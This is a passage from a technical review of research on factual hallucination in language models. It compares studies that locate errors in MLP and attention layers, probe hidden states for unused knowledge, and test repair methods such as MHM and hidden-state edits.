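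MHM beats plain fine-tuning on effectiveness in all six comparisons, by 3.7 to 11.2 points. Its specificity is higher in four of the six and lower in the other two, by 0.9 and 3.2 points. Both methods used the same training questions, eight passes and the same learning rate, so MHM's added terms very likely help. DoLa is the only method that beats MHM on effectiveness, and it does so only for Pythia on TruthfulQA, by 0.7 points.

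MHM is trained on the true answers and then tested on rewordings of the same questions, so the results don't show that it reduces errors on facts it wasn't trained on. Even on these rewordings, it scores below 50% in every column. Fine-tuning and MEND are fairer comparisons than in-context learning and DoLa, which aren't given the answers to the test questions.

Fine-tuning is also at a disadvantage because it doesn't use the model's wrong answer. TruthfulQA tests whether the model ranks true answers above false ones, so penalising the wrong answer could raise the score for reasons unrelated to attention. A fairer baseline would apply the same penalty at the output layer. *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) describes a method of roughly this kind, which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers sampled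 from the model itself. According to the same paper, training on answers from outside sources can promote hallucination. MHM's specificity test wouldn't detect this because it covers only questions the model could already answer.

### Does the repair support the diagnosis?

If early MLPs cause enrichment errors, the obvious repair would target them, but MHM applies both of its terms at layers 20 to 25, out of 32 in Llama-2 and Pythia and 28 in GPT-J. Yu and colleagues call these middle layers and chose them because their lens readings showed most information about the true answer there. They don't specify the token position at which they read the MLP outputs. The benchmark questions have no marked subject, so the MLP term may well act at the end of the prompt rather than at the subject, where enrichment takes place.

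A partial defence is that the early MLPs could also have changed, because a training signal at layer 20 passes back to earlier layers and the published description doesn't mention freezing any weights. Comparing the MLPs' weights before and after training would show how much they changed.

Yu and colleagues report no ablation (a run with one of the terms removed), so one term could be responsible for the whole gain. They also don't break the results down by kind of error. Both analyses would be needed to connect the repair to the two causes. If the diagnosis is right, the MLP term alone should mainly fix enrichment errors, and the attention term alone should mainly fix extraction errors.

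They do offer some indirect evidence. MEND does badly on TruthfulQA, which they attribute to the model's failure to separate the true answer from tempting wrong answers. DoLa does badly on Natural Questions, which they attribute to missing knowledge. These results fit the two-cause account, but they didn't sort the errors in either dataset by cause. The datasets also test the model differently, since it writes its own answer for Natural Questions and chooses among given answers for TruthfulQA.

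Even a repair aimed exactly at the blamed components would be weak evidence about the cause. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, located each one by causal tracing, and then edited the model at different layers to make it give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. In a variant closer to repair, where the edit had to restore the true answer despite noise on the subject, the tracing results had some relation to success, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

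Later work on editing supports this. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports near-perfect success from tuning nearly any module in any layer, with 160 locations tested in Llama 3 8B alone. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites evidence that editing later components can work better than editing early MLPs. It also notes that edits are often superficial, changing the output without giving the model knowledge it can use elsewhere. For example, a model that had learned that Anti Cimex is Swedish should also be able to name the continent it comes from, which paraphrases don't test.

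MHM's success at layers 20 to 25 is therefore compatible with a fault in the early MLPs, a fault in later attention, or both.

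## Do later studies find the same two kinds of error?

No one seems to have directly repeated Yu and colleagues' procedure, on the same models or on newer ones. Their categories do appear in later work. For example, the survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists enrichment and extraction hallucinations as separate causes of error, but it doesn't test them. The closest tests come from studies that sort errors by other rules, so their groups only partly overlap with Yu and colleagues' two kinds.

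### Does the wrong answer depend on the subject?

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort errors by how much the wrong answer depends on the subject. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago, it is using a strong, real link between Obama and Chicago, though he was not born there. If it completes the same sentence about the little-known Brenda Johnston with Portland, it probably has no such link to use.

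To tell the two apart, they block attention to the subject and measure how far the model's output probabilities shift, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They call an error an associated hallucination if the shift exceeds the average shift for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise.

They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. LLaMA got 3,506 right and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral's split was similar (3,354, 1,284 and 7,655). On most measures, LLaMA's associated errors look like its correct answers:

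| | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the subject's hidden state, relative to correct answers | 1 | close to 1 | about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15 |
| Share of answers, least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers, most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | low | low | clearly higher |

Popularity here means monthly Wikipedia page views. It is probably the best evidence in the table, because it isn't used in the sorting. Errors about obscure people are nearly all unassociated, which is what we would expect if the model had learned little about them. The entropy result agrees with the preprint's figures but not with the published ones.

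Cheang and colleagues also disrupted the subject's hidden states directly. This strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but had a much weaker effect on unassociated errors. The result is only partly independent of their sorting rule, though they regard it as independent confirmation. The subject's state can reach the end of the prompt only through attention, and they had already used the rule to pick out the errors for which that attention matters.

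Cheang and colleagues trained classifiers to separate errors from correct answers using LLaMA's internal states. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random error a higher error score than a random correct answer, which is 0.5 for guessing. The classifiers reached 0.91 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated ones. If a detector is tested on all errors together, as the preprint's was, its accuracy may therefore depend heavily on the proportion of each kind.

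Training the model to decline such questions gave a similar result. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that type, but also 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

Associated errors look like the natural counterpart of extraction errors, yet they make up only 16% of LLaMA's errors, whereas extraction errors were 78% of Llama-2's. There are several reasons not to read this as a contradiction:

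- The rules test different things. Yu and colleagues asked whether the true answer ranks in the top 1% in some layer, and Cheang and colleagues asked whether the wrong answer depends on the subject. A model with no trace of Honolulu could still answer Chicago because of Obama. That would be an associated error and also an enrichment error.
- The cutoffs push in opposite directions. A true answer can pass the top-1% rule by luck, whereas the average shift for correct answers is a stricter bar, which many of the correct answers must themselves fail.
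- ParaRel asks largely about countries, languages and the like, which may rank high for many subjects. The name of someone's mother rarely would.
- Llama-2-7B-chat is an older model with chat training, while LLaMA-3-8B is a base model.

Neither percentage is a general estimate of how often models fail to use what they know.

### Missing knowledge in other models

If enrichment errors come from missing knowledge, a model's hidden states should differ when it doesn't know the subject. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) tests an extreme case, invented names. The method subtracts one prompt's hidden state from that of a matched prompt, then passes the difference through the output layer to see which tokens it favors. At layer 28, the name Tesla added "alternating current" and Curie added "radioactivity", while invented names added only fragments of the names.

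On average, the hidden state also differed more between a real and an invented name (0.98 of the state's own size) than between two real names (0.70). The paper treats this comparison as only suggestive, because the real and invented names also differed more in length than the pairs of real names did.

The same paper has an example in which missing knowledge led to little more uncertainty. When asked for the heights of the real Mount Cook and the invented Mount Silverhorn, the model predicted a specific number for each with almost the same entropy (2.14 and 2.36). Unassociated errors may have higher entropy on average, but a model can still give a confident answer without knowledge of the subject.

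Early MLPs may not be responsible for missing knowledge in every family of models, since Choe and colleagues found early attention more important in Qwen-based ones. The top-1% rule uses only MLP outputs, so in such a model it could miss knowledge that attention had retrieved and count an extraction error as an enrichment error. No study seems to have traced Qwen's errors to its early layers.

### Can the right answer be read inside the model?

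The top-1% rule does not compare the right answer with other plausible answers. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) make that comparison in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They took 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset of facts about subjects of varying popularity, and tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each failure, they checked whether the first token of the right answer could be read from the middle layers at the end of the prompt. They counted it as readable only if it scored higher than all of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions about the same relation.

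They repeated the check with three readers:

| Reader | Readable share of failures, across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Classifier trained to pick the right answer from the decoys | 27–31% |
| Control: the same classifier trained on random labels | 10–15% |

If the right answer and eight decoys were equally likely to come first, the right answer would do so 11% of the time, which is about the rate in the control. So in a substantial minority of failures, the model contains specific evidence for the right answer. However, the three readers often identify different failures, and all three overlap on only 10% to 16%.

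These shares are much lower than Llama-2's 78%, but Yu and colleagues read the MLP outputs at the subject, while Ruscio and Thompson read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. If attention never moves the right answer from the subject to the end, it will be unreadable there even though enrichment worked. Ruscio and Thompson's unreadable failures could therefore include both enrichment errors and extraction errors in which the answer never reached the end. In the readable failures, the right answer reached the end but the model favored another.

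One might expect such near misses, "one step away" from the right answer in Yu and colleagues' phrase, to be easy to repair. Ruscio and Thompson tested this by editing the final hidden state h:

h′ = h + (T − π) × u

u is the right answer's output vector, scaled to length one, and π is how far h already points in that direction. T is the median of π among the answers the model gets right. The edit gives the right answer as much support as it typically has when the model answers correctly.

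Raising a word's score doesn't always give it the highest score, because output vectors overlap and the same edit can raise other words too. In the invented three-word model used earlier to explain the logit lens, Sweden's final score was 4 and France's was 5. An edit that raises Sweden to 8 also raises France to 8.2, so France still has the highest score. Sweden has the highest score if the edit raises it to 10, because France then rises only to 9.8.

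In the eight real models, the edit put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for a random change of the same size. Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that started about equally far behind. The readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear in five. They call these pairings provisional because repeated questions could have mixed up some records. Five Qwen3 models, tested without that problem, showed a difference in the same direction, which was clear in three.

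A correct first token often did not lead to a fully correct answer. Only 31% to 38% of the edited failures ended in one. Yu and colleagues scored only a single token, so some answers they counted as correct may also have gone wrong after that token.

### Late MLPs or late attention?

Ruscio and Thompson also used a different kind of patching to test upper-layer MLPs, which only the preprint lists as a source of error. For each model, they found 18 to 45 facts that it recalled under one prompt format but missed under another. They then copied internal states from the end of the successful prompt into the failing one and let the remaining layers run. As a control, they copied states from a successful prompt about a different fact.

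| Copied into the failing prompt | Right first token, same fact | Right first token, different fact | Models with a clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the last quarter of the layers | 56–89% | 0–12% | 7 of 8 |
| MLP outputs in the last quarter | 50–90% | 0–10% | 8 of 8 |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 24–64% | 0–36% | 2 of 8 |

Late MLP outputs helped more consistently than late attention outputs, which supports the preprint's decision to include upper MLPs. Ruscio and Thompson warn that finding a clear effect for one component and an unclear effect for another doesn't show that the two differ. Copying components from the middle layers also worked in 39% to 74% of cases. Attention may do much of its extraction before the last quarter of the layers. If so, late MLPs would be passing on or strengthening an answer that attention had already selected.

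These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original code normalised the final hidden state twice. The correction withdraws the conclusions that the decisive support comes from the late layers and that models fall into two types according to what limits them.

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, also implicate late MLPs. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, one of the models Yu and colleagues studied. They wrote up to four wordings for each relation, giving over 30,000 prompts, and compared wordings that produced the right answer with those that didn't. For example, "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" produced the right answer, mathematics, but "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" produced a reply that this was unclear.

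They applied the logit lens at the end of the prompt and found the layer where the right answer most often ranked first. At that layer, it ranked first in 78% of successes but only 31% of failures, on average across relations. So in most failures, the right answer never became prominent there. In some failures it rose and then fell, and late MLPs did more than attention to lower its rank and promote the wrong output.

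Jiang and colleagues count vague and irrelevant replies as hallucinations. Of the roughly 200 failures they classified by hand, only about half named a wrong entity. This may partly explain why their classifier, which tracks the output token's probability through the layers, identified failures with 88% accuracy, while Cheang and colleagues found associated errors so hard to detect.

### Stored facts that go unused

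The clearest support for the general idea that models fail to use facts they have stored comes from their behaviour. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each question six times. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were, and set aside the rest. They then changed the prompt and asked the questions about known facts again.

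Depending on the model, dataset and prompt, 4% to 24% of the answers to known questions were now wrong. The highest rates came from prompts that included false answers to other questions. Even with a prompt that asked for factual and precise answers, 4% to 12% of the answers to known questions were wrong. With that prompt, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

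Adding an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but only 1% to 3% of those on unknown facts. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a fact counted as known only if the model had already answered the question correctly under another prompt. Almost any change of wording might therefore bring back some of those correct answers.

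Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, applied a similar distinction to larger models. They built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, sampling eight answers to every question. In their terms, a model encodes a fact if it can usually supply the missing answer when given the passage that leads up to it. It knows the fact only if it is usually right on each of four stand-alone questions, two of which ask for the fact in reverse. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

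Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% directly. Letting the models reason before answering cut this to 11% or 12%. The main problem with rare facts was recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed.

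The size of the gap depends partly on the test, which counts a fact as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two passage-based tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A passage of about 100 words can also make an answer easier to guess. But these choices are unlikely to explain why reasoning helps so much more with encoded facts. It recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

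Behaviour alone can't show that a model's failure to use a stored fact is an extraction error. A fact stored in the weights may not be retrieved, meaning that the layers may not load it for a particular prompt. A model might store the Boardwalk gig in a form that its early layers load when they process "Oasis" but not when they process "Boardwalk club". The model would then fail at enrichment on the reverse question, even though it encodes the fact. Reasoning might help simply by bringing the word "Oasis" into the text.

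Behaviour can narrow down the cause of an error in one case, when two prompts both begin with the subject. The subject's hidden states are then identical in both prompts, because they can't depend on later words. If a model answers "Isaac Barrow works in the field of" correctly and "Isaac Barrow's domain of work is" incorrectly, the subject's state was good enough for the right answer, and the failure must have arisen later. Jiang and colleagues include such pairs among their wordings but don't analyse them separately.

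### False associations as a rival explanation

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, explain errors without a failed step. In their account, a model answers wrongly when the prompt contains words that training has tied more strongly to a false answer than to the true one. They measure the tie between a piece of the input and a piece of the output as:

Ψ = log( P(output piece, given the input piece) / P(output piece) )

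In the paper's example, the input to OLMo-7B describes a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". The right continuation is Elvis Crespo. Adding that the singer never watched The Lion King made Elton John, who wrote songs for that film, more likely. If, to take invented numbers, "Elton John" appeared in 1% of all outputs but in 8% of those where the input mentions The Lion King, Ψ would be log 8, or about 2.1.

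If the pieces of a prompt act independently, their Ψ values add, and the model gives the answer with the larger total. Sun and colleagues distinguish two cases. When the false tie is much stronger than the true one, the model is confidently wrong. When both ties are close to zero, as with a very rare fact, the answer is close to random. These cases resemble associated and unassociated errors, and more loosely extraction and enrichment errors, but in this account both come from one process working normally on misleading statistics.

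To find the words responsible for a false answer, the method places pieces of the prompt in many random contexts and counts how often the same answer returns. It identified causes better than standard attribution methods did, and the associations it found matched the model's training text. The theory behind it is weaker, because words in a prompt are rarely independent and the theorem shows only that transformers can represent such combinations of words, not that trained models rely on them.

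Other findings fit this account, including the strong associations between subjects and wrong answers in Yu and colleagues' data. Ruscio and Thompson found that the average final state, before anything specific to the question is added, favoured the wrong answer in 67% to 82% of failures. They also found that this average state tends to favour common tokens.

But a strong false answer seems to be only part of the problem. When Ruscio and Thompson lowered the leading wrong answer to the level that competitors have in successful cases, the right token came first in only 3% to 8% of failures. When they raised the right answer instead, it came first in 83% to 92%. This suggests that in most failures the right answer has too little support to beat even a competitor of ordinary strength, though a test at the output doesn't identify the original cause.
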